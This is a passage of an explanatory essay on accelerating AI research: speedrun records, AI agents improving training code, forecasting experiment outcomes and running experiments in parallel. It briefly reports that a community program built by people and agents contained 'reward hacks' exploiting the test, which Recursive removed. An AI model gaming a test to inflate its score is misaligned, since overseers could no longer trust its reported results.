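The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. The fastest published time appears to be 77.5 seconds, 35 times as fast as the baseline. The AI company Recursive claims this time in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), down from 79.7 seconds.

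By early 2025, the time had fallen 15-fold and the amount of text needed had fallen almost as much, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. The chips were therefore processing text only about 10% faster than at the start, although many of the records had come from faster code. Presumably the better architecture and optimiser needed more arithmetic per token, which offset most of the gain from the faster code.

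### Four records taken apart

Muon reduced the number of steps. Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, so the update to them is also a matrix, and it is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so that the model also learns from the weak directions. Calculating this exactly would make the optimiser too slow to be useful. Instead, Muon scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1 and then changes every strength x five times by the rule

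x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

This takes only matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. A direction of strength 1 ends up at 0.70 and one of strength 0.1 at 0.71, and Jordan found that this rough equality is good enough. He estimates that Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text and adds less than 2% to the running time. When he and a colleague introduced it, the record fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Two weeks later, dividing Muon's extra work among the eight chips made the steps faster and cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes.

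The next record, also in October 2024, came from upgrading PyTorch, the software library the training program uses. The time fell from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. The upgrade made the steps faster and presumably didn't change what the model learned from each one.

The November record, which cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, probably changed both factors. A model's attention mechanism relates each token to earlier ones. If it compares every pair, the computation grows with the square of the passage length, and the earlier program limited passages to 1,024 tokens. A new PyTorch tool, FlexAttention, made it practical to use passages of about 64,000 tokens and skip most of the comparisons. The model could then draw on more context when predicting a token, while each step still took little computation.

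A record-setting run in late January 2025 cut training time from 2.99 to 2.93 minutes by using smaller batches, which meant more but shorter steps. With only eight chips, the saving in data outweighed the extra steps. A company with unlimited chips would prefer larger batches and fewer steps, even though that would take more data.

So the speedrun's 35-fold gain doesn't show how far better software lowers the latency limit. A separate track of the contest comes closer to measuring this, because it counts steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, such as the learning rate and the parameters' starting values. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a 2026 test of AI agents, the baseline needed 3,290 steps and the best human entry needed 2,600, a reduction of 21%. This figure leaves out some of the largest savings, because the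 baseline was already well tuned and the architecture was fixed, but it is still far smaller than the 35-fold gain.

### AI agents join the contest

In 2025, AI agents had trouble even reproducing improvements that people had already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the speedrun into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent got the training program behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some agents also got hints, such as pseudocode or a description like one in a research paper. Recent models struggled even when the hints were detailed.

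By April 2026, the contest's official history credited four records jointly to an AI agent and a person. One agent, Station, noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a problem people had missed for months. METR rates the ideas behind all four records as shallow or moderate, but finds them similar to recent human contributions. Nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts came before the records or how much computing power the agents used.

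In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), the AI company Prime Intellect then reported a larger test of agents on the step-counting track. Two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 chip-hours. If each run used eight chips, the average run took about ten minutes, and doing them all in sequence would have taken 73 days. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but when the company required every idea to be new, they could not improve on the baseline.

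In August, after people had brought the step count down to 2,600, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726, or 82% of the way to the human record. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over about the next week. These results are noisy, because the company usually started at least three attempts per model and continued the most promising one. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. The stronger models tried much the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully, for instance by retrying a failed idea after the rest of the program had changed.

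In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary agent runs, it estimated that people become better value than agents at a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. Agents would therefore be the cheaper choice for at most about a further 1% improvement.

### Autoresearch and Anthropic's training-code task

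Karpathy's 2026 autoresearch project holds training time constant instead of the loss. An agent edits a small training program, trains a model for five minutes on one chip, keeps the change if the loss improved, and tries again. It can run about 100 experiments in eight hours. The improvements don't shorten these experiments, but they can shorten other training runs. The blogger adlrocha recounts in *Auto-research* that changes found this way cut the time to train nanochat to the level of the full-size GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

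Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents later worked together on Karpathy's task. Recursive claims that the group's best program needed about 1.3 times as much training time as its own system's program to match Karpathy's original overnight result. Recursive first had to remove minor "reward hacks" (changes that exploit the test to get a better score) from the group's program.

Anthropic tests each new version of Claude by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

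Anthropic designed this test and ran it on its own models. According to Prime Intellect, it uses ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models got better at this kind of engineering, but it is little help in estimating how much time they could save on a large run whose code experts have already spent years optimising.

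### How much a company could save on its own runs

Much of the speedrun's gain came from applying ideas that already existed. METR sorted the records by the origin of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work contributed another factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. Leading companies presumably use most of the published techniques already, so I expect their speedup over the same period to be closer to 1.6 than to the speedrun's total of 31.

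Some gains also shrink with scale. Jordan enlarged the program of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the full-size GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That made it 2.5 times cheaper, whereas the speedrun on the small model was already three and a half to four times as fast as its baseline. Jordan concedes that some of the contest's tricks will probably not work in much larger models, particularly those that restrict the values a model can produce. Muon did carry over, and the developers of the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted it. Willison (2026) quotes a report that nanochat had reached the level of the full-size GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, with many of the latest improvements taken from the speedrun.

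A fixed target can also reward changes that aren't real improvements. Contestants keep whatever lowers the loss on the same held-out text, so some changes may suit that text better than language in general. The significance test guards against luck in a single submission, but less well against luck across many. If contestants tried 100 variants whose true average loss was exactly 3.28, about one would pass by chance. After the 21st record, Jordan banned a setting that cut about three seconds from the timed run but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation, so a researcher waiting for a result would have had no reason to use it.

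Further gains are getting harder to find. The first 15-fold speed-up took less than eight months, while the next halving, from three minutes to about a minute and a half, took 14 months. Hardware also limits how fast each step can run. On a benchmark of 235 kernels, Recursive reports raising the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated hardware limit. Detecting an improvement half as large also takes about four times as many runs, but these can run in parallel, so they mainly require more chips rather than more time.

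Finally, companies may not want shorter runs. Frontier runs kept getting longer, which suggests that companies used most of their efficiency gains to build better models.

### Keeping experiments small

Exploratory experiments don't have to grow with frontier models. If a model with a loss of 3.28 is good enough for comparing two optimisers, a researcher can keep the model small and use all the savings from better software to shorten the experiment.

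Shorter runs matter most when thinking gets faster. Suppose she spends 30 minutes between runs deciding what to try next. With a 45-minute run, even instant thinking could make her work only 1.7 times as fast. With a 77.5-second run, it could make her work 24 times as fast. AI systems that improve the training code can therefore also gain more from thinking faster.

However, the contest's timing excludes compilation, which is part of her wait. In early 2025, Jordan's program took about five minutes to compile the first time it ran. If every new experiment has to be compiled this way, the ceiling rises only from 1.6 to 5.8, because compiling now takes most of the time between her decision and the result. Faster compilation would then help her more than another training record.

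Researchers sometimes study small models for their own sake. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data. The cost of training these models slows the testing of new ideas. Contestants cut the training time on a single chip from 74.32 minutes to 0.92 by using 22 times fewer datasets and processing each one almost four times as fast. Researchers in the field can therefore test an idea on such a model in under a minute.

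Better software helps much less with experiments on how a language model learns to do a day-long task. A better training program can reduce the number of attempts the model needs, but it hardly shortens an attempt in which the model spends most of the day waiting for outside programs.

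## Predicting results so that some experiments can be skipped or cut short

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result well enough doesn't have to wait for it. Suppose she has ten ideas, exactly one of which works, and each takes a week to test. If she tests them one at a time in random order, she finds the one that works after 5.5 weeks on average. If she can predict well enough to rank that idea in the top three every time, with an equal chance of each place, and tests them in that order, she finds it after 2 weeks on average.

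The search went 2.75 times as fast because she skipped most of the failures, though each test took as long as before. Even with a perfect ranking, the search would take a week, since she would still have to test the good idea to confirm that it works. With enough chips to run all ten tests at once, she could also finish in a week without any ranking, so good predictions can partly replace a bigger cluster.

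Researchers make such predictions from small runs, from the beginning of a run, or from a description of the idea alone.

### Fitting a curve to small runs

The loss of a language model falls smoothly as its training computation C grows, roughly according to

loss = c + a/C^b

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the amount of computation, C, used to train it. A team trains several small models of the same design with different amounts of computation, finds the constants a, b and c that best fit their losses, and uses the formula to calculate the loss for a much larger C.

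Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the computation of the one before, end with losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. The second tenfold increase lowered the loss four-fifths as much as the first. In a formula of this form that ratio stays the same, so three more tenfold increases should lower the loss by 0.13, 0.10 and 0.08, to about 2.33. If chance had made the third loss 2.65, the forecast would have been 2.39. Because an error of 0.01 in one small run can shift the forecast by 0.06, teams fit more than three runs.

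To compare two designs, a team can fit a curve to each and train only the one with the better forecast. Suppose a second design has losses of 3.10, 2.85 and 2.65 in the small runs. Each is worse than the first design's, but the loss falls faster with size, and the same calculation predicts 2.26 at the large size. A team that compared only the small runs would have chosen the wrong design.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code by fitting a curve to results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run. If a run of that size took 90 days, one with a ten-thousandth of the computation would take about 22 hours on a hundredth of the chips.

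But predicting a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict its success rate on a set of programming problems, but found some abilities hard to predict. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Copying settings from a small model

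A large run needs a learning rate and many other settings, and trying several values at full size would take several full runs. Small models are much quicker to tune. But with the usual way of setting up a model, the best learning rate changes as the width of the layers (how many numbers each layer handles at once) increases.

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that removes most of this shift. Each output of a layer adds up contributions from all its inputs, so changing every parameter by the same small amount can move the output 32 times as far in a layer 32 times as wide. With the common optimiser Adam, the method divides the learning rate for such layers by 32 and rescales the parameters' starting values to match. A training step then changes the outputs by about as much at either width. With these adjustments, the best learning rate for the small model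 is also close to the best for the large one.

Researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model, which then did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size. The method doesn't work for every setting. Settings that keep a model from memorising its training data, for instance, may still need tuning at full size.

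### Stopping a run early

A researcher can also extrapolate a run's early loss curve and stop the run if the forecast looks bad. But a run that lags early or midway can still finish ahead, because training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which often makes the loss drop quickly.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked them to predict the rest. A score of 0 means a forecast is no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it is perfect. On pretraining runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70, barely better than the 0.66 of a program that only extends curves. On reinforcement learning runs, where the curves are much noisier, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting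 program.

Language models help more when the early loss curve lacks the information needed to predict the result. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted which run in each of the 36 pairs would end with the lower loss. Choosing the run that was ahead early on would have been right 46% of the time.

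They also replayed ten groups of pretraining runs. The runs within each group differed in settings such as the learning rate. Every run got a fifth of its planned training, and then only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol rated most promising in each group continued. The selected runs ended up very close to the best in their groups, and this method used about two-thirds less training than finishing every run. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, however, the model's forecasts were no better than keeping whichever runs were ahead.

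How much time early stopping saves depends on how many experiments can run at once. Suppose a researcher wants to compare eight seven-day runs and has chips for one at a time. Finishing all eight takes 56 days, while running each for a fifth of its length and then finishing only the best takes 16.8. If she has chips for all eight at once, both plans take seven days because the best run still has to finish. Early stopping then saves computation but no time, unless she trusts the forecast of the final results enough to start her next experiment after 1.4 days.

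The forecasts also gave little warning that a run was about to fail. When a failure was 2% of the planned run away, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one only about three times in four. A monitor that stopped runs on such weak evidence would also stop many healthy ones.

### Asking which idea will win

The fastest method is to read two ideas and predict which will do better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, and the results showing which did better. Their test set had 1,585 pairs, each including at least one idea published after their model's training data ended. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. The model picked the better idea 77% of the time. Without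 fine-tuning, the leading models of the time did about as well as chance.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs from that field. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the AI system was right for 29 (64.4%). Using only the expert who scored highest on these same pairs in each topic would have given 27 right answers. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, so the comparison is weak evidence about researchers who have thought about a problem for months. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

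These accuracies determine how long the researcher with ten ideas has to search. She tests every bad idea ranked above the good one before she reaches it. If the forecaster wrongly ranks a bad idea above the good one in a fraction e of comparisons, the researcher tests an average of 9e bad ideas first, and the search takes an average of 1 + 9e weeks.

| Comparisons the forecaster gets right | Average time to find the good idea |
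|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5 weeks |
| 64% (unpublished projects) | 4.3 weeks |
| 77% (full test set) | 3.1 weeks |
| 89% | 2 weeks |
| 100% | 1 week |

The two-week search therefore needs a better forecaster than the one from 2025. Comparing a good idea with a useless one may also be easier than comparing two methods that were both good enough to appear in a paper.

### Forecasters in 2026

Newer models can make useful forecasts without fine-tuning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning competitions. They ran each change once and asked five models to predict the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its forecasts explained about half of the variation in the results.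 Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea it predicted would do best would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change raised the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2, so a company that tested only ideas with very high forecasts would miss some of its best ones. The test runs took at most 15 minutes, and it is unclear whether the models would do as well on the long runs that companies would most like to skip.

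A model forecasts experimental results more accurately when it is given earlier ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. When the model was given earlier experiments from the same project, the correlation between its ranking and the true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77 on average. When it chose 3 of 16 candidates, access to those earlier experiments more than halved the gain lost by missing the best candidate.

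These records helped more than extra thinking. In one project, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort raised it to 0.89. If this holds generally, faster thinking alone won't make AI systems good at skipping experiments, because they also need results that somebody had to wait for. Bansal and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning, which raised the share of variation explained by Opus 5.5's forecasts from 35% to 49%. Old results can also help in new projects. With records from four other pretraining projects and none from the one in question, the average correlation in Wang and colleagues' study rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

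In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much time forecasts can save. A research agent proposed 15 new versions of a program at each step, and a language model chose which one to run. The agent then took about 15 hours to reach the average score it otherwise reached in 24. A second chooser ran small pilot experiments before deciding. This slowed the agent at first, but it also reached the unguided agent's final score after about 15 hours and ended with the highest score of the three setups.

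### When prediction fails

Some effects do not appear at small scale. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2. A team that tried it only on models of GPT-2's size might see no benefit, predict none at larger scales, and drop the method. The interviewee suggested looking for the smallest scale that is still informative, but a team may have to try larger scales to find it.

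Random variation between runs also limits how accurate predictions can be. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and measured their errors relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.61. By rerunning 24 experiments nine times each, they estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' errors are about halfway between these two figures.

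A forecaster can also get worse as researchers rely on it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a forecaster to train another model to propose improvements, because they estimated that testing every proposal would cost over $16 million. But the training favoured proposals that the forecaster overrated. When the forecaster's records stayed fixed, its rankings ended up worse than random. The researchers largely avoided this by regularly running the proposals with the highest forecasts and adding the results to the records.

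This remedy finds overrated ideas, but an underrated idea may never be tested. For one of Bansal and colleagues' competitions, identifying dog breeds, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that it expected to lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop, but the score rose by a standard deviation. If the researchers had skipped the run, they would have missed the improvement, and later forecasts would have repeated the mistake. A team that relies on forecasts should therefore also test some low-ranked ideas.

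Surprises like this are often the reason for running an experiment. If a researcher is 90% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, the result gives her, on average, less than half the information it would if she thought both answers equally likely. Good forecasts let her skip the predictable runs, but she still has to wait for the ones she can't predict, and she learns the most from those.

### How much better could research taste get?

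The people Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much AI systems could gain by choosing experiments better. One expected little gain, arguing that past experiments offer limited guidance. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence against this argument, at least for changes to small language models. Another interviewee expected a larger gain because the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest.

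A power law in the value of experiments does not show that prediction would save many runs, because researchers may already be finding many of the best experiments. With perfect forecasts they would need one run per success, so the search could speed up by at most the number of runs they now need per success. That number is about 500 if one idea in a thousand works and they test ideas in random order, but only 3 if their judgement already ranks the good idea third on average. If the good idea shows its value only in a three-month run, researchers must still wait three months even if they choose it first.

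Some extrapolate from differences between people to argue that better judgement could get far more out of the same chips. If the best researcher at a company gets ten times as much out of them as the median one, an AI system two such gaps above the best would get 100 times as much as the best. The tenfold gap is a guess, and the argument assumes that better judgement keeps increasing output at the same rate far beyond the human range. That assumption is doubtful when only a few runs per success are left to save, because results are noisy and need to be confirmed.

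*TasteVal* comes closest to measuring taste directly. The tested model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes all the code. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip, with one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how long models and human experts took to reach the same score, using the best of at least two expert attempts per task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as fast as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with no sign of a ceiling at the human level.

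But the models' final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. The tasks have quick, reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the advantage of the two models they tested roughly halved, though four tasks are too few to be sure. The problems are also fixed in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, where a few very valuable ideas could make the most difference.

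Foster and colleagues' experiment suggests that choosing better among ideas already proposed can raise scores only a little. The agent's average score was 0.684 without a chooser and 0.729 with the better chooser. Always running the candidate that would score best on the agent's own validation data would have given 0.748, so the chooser achieved about 70% of that gain. A model that proposed better candidates could still score much higher.

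Taste also includes designing experiments that answer more than one question. If her ten ideas do not interfere with one another, the researcher can test five of them in one run and keep halving the remaining candidates, as engineers do when they search for a faulty code change. She would find the idea that works after 3.4 weeks on average, without having to predict which one it is.

In *TasteVal*, the models still lacked some of the experts' habits. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also often bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

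## Running experiments in parallel instead of in sequence

While a researcher waits for a result, she can start a follow-up experiment for each result she might get. When the real result arrives, she keeps the follow-up that fits it and discards the rest. This speculative experimentation uses extra chips to save time. Processors use a similar technique called speculative execution. When a program reaches a branch and the processor doesn't yet have the information to determine which path to take, the processor predicts the path, continues along it, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong.

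### The price of trying everything

Suppose a training recipe requires five choices in a row, with four options for each, and every run takes a week. A researcher can test the four options for the first choice side by side, adopt the best, then move on to the second. This takes five weeks and 20 runs. If she runs every combination at once, she finishes in one week but needs 4^5, or 1,024, runs, which is about 51 times the compute.

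She can also settle a few choices at a time:

| Choices settled each week | Weeks | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 20 |
| Two, then two, then one | 3 | 36 |
| Three, then two | 2 | 80 |
| All five | 1 | 1,024 |

Shortening the work from five weeks to three takes only 16 extra runs, while shortening it from two weeks to one takes 944.

She needs to test the combinations only if the best option for one choice depends on the others. If it doesn't, she could settle all five choices in a week with one run at her current settings and 15 runs that each change a single setting. But she may not think of the options for the second choice until she has seen the result of the first, in which case more chips would not let her test them any earlier.

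### How guessing lowers the price

The researcher can also bet on one path. She tests the four options for the first choice, guesses which will win, tests the options for the second choice on top of that guess, and continues to the end of the project, all in the same week. The tests for the first choice always count. Those for the second count only if her first guess was right, and those for the third only if her first two guesses were both right. If each guess is right with probability q and the sequence of choices never ends, a week settles an average of

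1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1 / (1 − q)

choices. At q = 0.7, this is 3.3. A project with five choices gains less because it cuts off the longest lucky streaks. It takes one week, plus another for each of the four guesses that turns out wrong.

| Chance that each guess is right | Choices settled per week, unlimited look-ahead | Average length of five-choice project | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (random) | 1.3 | 4 weeks | 50 |
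| 50% | 2 | 3 weeks | 40 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.2 weeks | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.4 weeks | 24 |

At 70%, she finishes 2.3 times as fast for 1.6 times the compute. Covering every possibility in two weeks would take 80 runs.

The formula assumes that the guesses are independent and equally accurate, no matter how many steps ahead they are made. That is probably too optimistic for research, because forecasts improve with earlier results from the same project, and a researcher guessing several steps ahead doesn't have those results yet. If her chance of being right fell from 70% for the first guess to 50% for the second and 30% for the third, and she could guess no further, she would settle an average of 2.2 choices a week.

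*TomasuLLM* (2026) applies this kind of speculation to the steps of AI agents, where a wrong prediction cancels only the work built on it. *ASAP* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions more cautiously, in a program that searches for good training settings. While one run trains, the program predicts its score and uses the prediction to pick the next settings. If the real score is close enough to the prediction, the next run starts immediately. Otherwise, the program picks again. This method can save only the time spent picking. It saved about 10% per run across nine tasks with short runs and a few percent where training took hours. AI systems that think faster would gain even less, because picking would take them hardly any time.

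Starting the next attempt before the current one finishes can save more time. Shi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Forking*, built an agent that gets unfamiliar software projects running. It tries several ways of installing a project at once, and while a slow command runs, it predicts how the command will fail and tests a fix in parallel. If the prediction is wrong, only one short attempt is wasted. On one database project, the agent installed a missing compiler before the failure appeared and finished in 11.4 minutes instead of 28.5. Across 334 tasks, average setup time fell by 22% to 42%, depending on the language model, and more of the setups succeeded.

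### Dropping weak runs and copying strong ones

Successive halving briefly trains many candidates, then continues training only the best. Suppose a researcher wants to compare eight settings, and full training takes eight days. She trains all eight models for one day, continues the best four until day two, the best two until day four, and the winner until day eight. This takes 20 model-days of compute instead of 64, where a model-day is one model's share of the chips for one day. In general, each round keeps the best 1/η of the candidates and trains them until their total training time is η times as long. In this example, η is 2.

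Successive halving, like other kinds of early stopping, saves no time if all eight runs fit on the chips at once, so it mainly helps when throughput is the limit.

One slow run can delay a whole round, because the algorithm has to compare all the candidates before it continues any of them. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) removes this wait with an asynchronous version, which promotes a candidate as soon as it ranks well among those that have finished the round so far. Some promotions are mistakes, but *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, says they do little harm because rankings after short and long training are often fairly consistent. The exception is settings that do well only late in training, which halving tends to discard. Research agents now use early screening too, and *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system that checks each strategy on a small sample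 of data and a short training run before full training.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, which adjusts the settings while the models train. A group of models starts with different settings. At intervals, the weaker models copy the parameters of the stronger ones, change the settings slightly, and continue training. This produces a schedule, such as a learning rate that changes over the run, instead of one fixed value.

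If a full run takes ten days, ten runs in sequence, with an adjustment between runs, take 100 days. Training ten models side by side and comparing their results daily also allows nine rounds of adjustment, but takes ten days and uses the same compute. However, each comparison favors quick gains. A model whose learning rate is lowered too early can win a comparison and still lead the group to a worse result. Parameters also can't simply be copied between models of different shapes, so the method is better suited to tuning a design than to finding one.

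### What batched bandits say about rounds

Statisticians study how much a learner loses by choosing experiments in batches. In a bandit problem, the learner divides T trials among several options whose average payoffs are unknown. Each trial gives a noisy payoff, and regret is the total payoff lost by not choosing the best option every time. A fully sequential learner sees each payoff before its next trial, while a batched learner sees payoffs only when a batch ends, as when doctors treat a group of patients before looking at the results.

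*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet and colleagues, 2015) analysed the case of two options, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao and colleagues, 2019) extended the results to many options. The number of batches needs to grow only like log log T, where T is the total number of trials, to keep the worst-case regret close to that of the best sequential method.

To see why a few batches are enough, suppose a learner has a million trials to divide between two options with payoffs between 0 and 1. The batches end after about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000, 422,000 and 1,000,000 trials, and after each one the learner drops an option if it is clearly worse. Compared with always using the better option, the first batch can lose at most about 1,000 in total payoff. If both options survive it, their payoffs probably differ by no more than about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so the next 31,000 trials lose at most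 about 1,000 more. Ignoring constant factors, the same limit applies to each later batch, which can be much longer because the surviving options are closer in payoff. The total loss with five batches is therefore within a small factor of the loss when the learner decides after every trial.

Matching a sequential learner outside the worst case as well requires more batches. The worst case for T trials is a pair of options so close that T trials barely separate them. When the gap is larger, a sequential learner does much better. Gao and colleagues showed that matching that performance takes at least about log T / log log T batches, and *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) finds that a number proportional to log T is enough.

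Research breaks several assumptions behind these results:

- The options are fixed from the start. In research, many of the best ideas come from earlier results.
- An option's average payoff doesn't change. In research, one improvement may work only after another is in place.
- The learner can run each batch all at once. In the example, the last batch has 578,000 trials, so saving rounds requires enormous capacity.
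- Every trial counts towards the score, as every patient does in a clinical trial. A company cares mostly about the best method it ends up with, and a failed experiment costs it only compute and time.

The theory is therefore good evidence that tuning a known list of settings needs few rounds. It offers little evidence about projects in which each result suggests the next question, and some computations provably need many rounds.

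### Agents that run many experiments at once

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents enough chips or workers to test this. SkyPilot, which makes software for launching jobs on clusters, gave one agent 16 chips and Karpathy's autoresearch task, in which each training run takes five minutes. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, and about 700 gave valid results. SkyPilot estimates that one chip would have needed 72 hours to reach the same loss, so the agent was nine times as fast but used 1.8 times the chip time (128 chip-hours instead of 72).

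The 72-hour figure comes from a simulation and matches the time one chip would need to run about 700 experiments. A sequential agent might have needed fewer, since it would have seen every result before choosing the next run. But the parallel agent also searched differently, testing grids of 10 to 13 variants at a time. In one wave, it compared six model widths and found that wider models did better. Its last 200 or so experiments produced almost no improvement.

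Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, measured the trade-off directly. They gave teams of 1, 3, 7 or 15 AI workers the same total number of tokens. One task was to speed up a small program for a simulated chip, scored by how many clock cycles the program took. The other four tasks were large programming projects.

| Workers | Chip program: hours | Chip program: final cycles (fewer is better) | Programming projects: average hours |
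|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1,109 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 1,112 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 1,113 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 1,107 | 8.5 |

On the chip program, 15 workers finished 6.6 times as fast as one and did just as well, although the larger teams had trailed by up to 337 cycles earlier, when a quarter of the tokens had been used. On the programming projects, 15 workers were 7.3 times as fast, but the best score always came from a smaller team, which on one project was a single worker. Most of these figures come from one run each, and the token budget doesn't include the computing power used to run and score the programs.

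Parallel attempts can also produce better results than a single long one. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of spending the same budget on 13 research and engineering tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, one long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54. The third method, which resembles population-based training, scored 0.78. At three points it starts four branches, keeps the best one and lets it continue alone. After the first round, the new branches start from the winner's files but without its chat history. If time is proportional to spending, this schedule should also take less than half as long as the single run.

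In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The agents did 800 hours of work in five days, which would have taken one agent at least 33 days. Each training run took less than two hours. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with 23% for the best of four known methods that two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning. The researchers did not run one agent alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the success came from working in parallel.

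Long experiments limit how much time agents can save by running them in parallel. *AgentJet* (2026) reports that a single reinforcement learning experiment often takes more than 10 hours and sometimes several days. Its agents run the experiments within each stage in parallel, but they design each stage from the findings of the previous one. At more than 10 hours per stage, five stages take more than two days, however many chips the agents have.

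### How much work the agents duplicate

Agents working in parallel tend to try the same ideas. When the nine agents in the Anthropic experiment chose their own starting points, they soon concentrated on a few approaches and improved more slowly than agents with assigned directions. In one of Cai and colleagues' tasks, eight independent runs settled into five groups of similar solutions and mostly stayed there. Their final scores ranged from 68 to 100.

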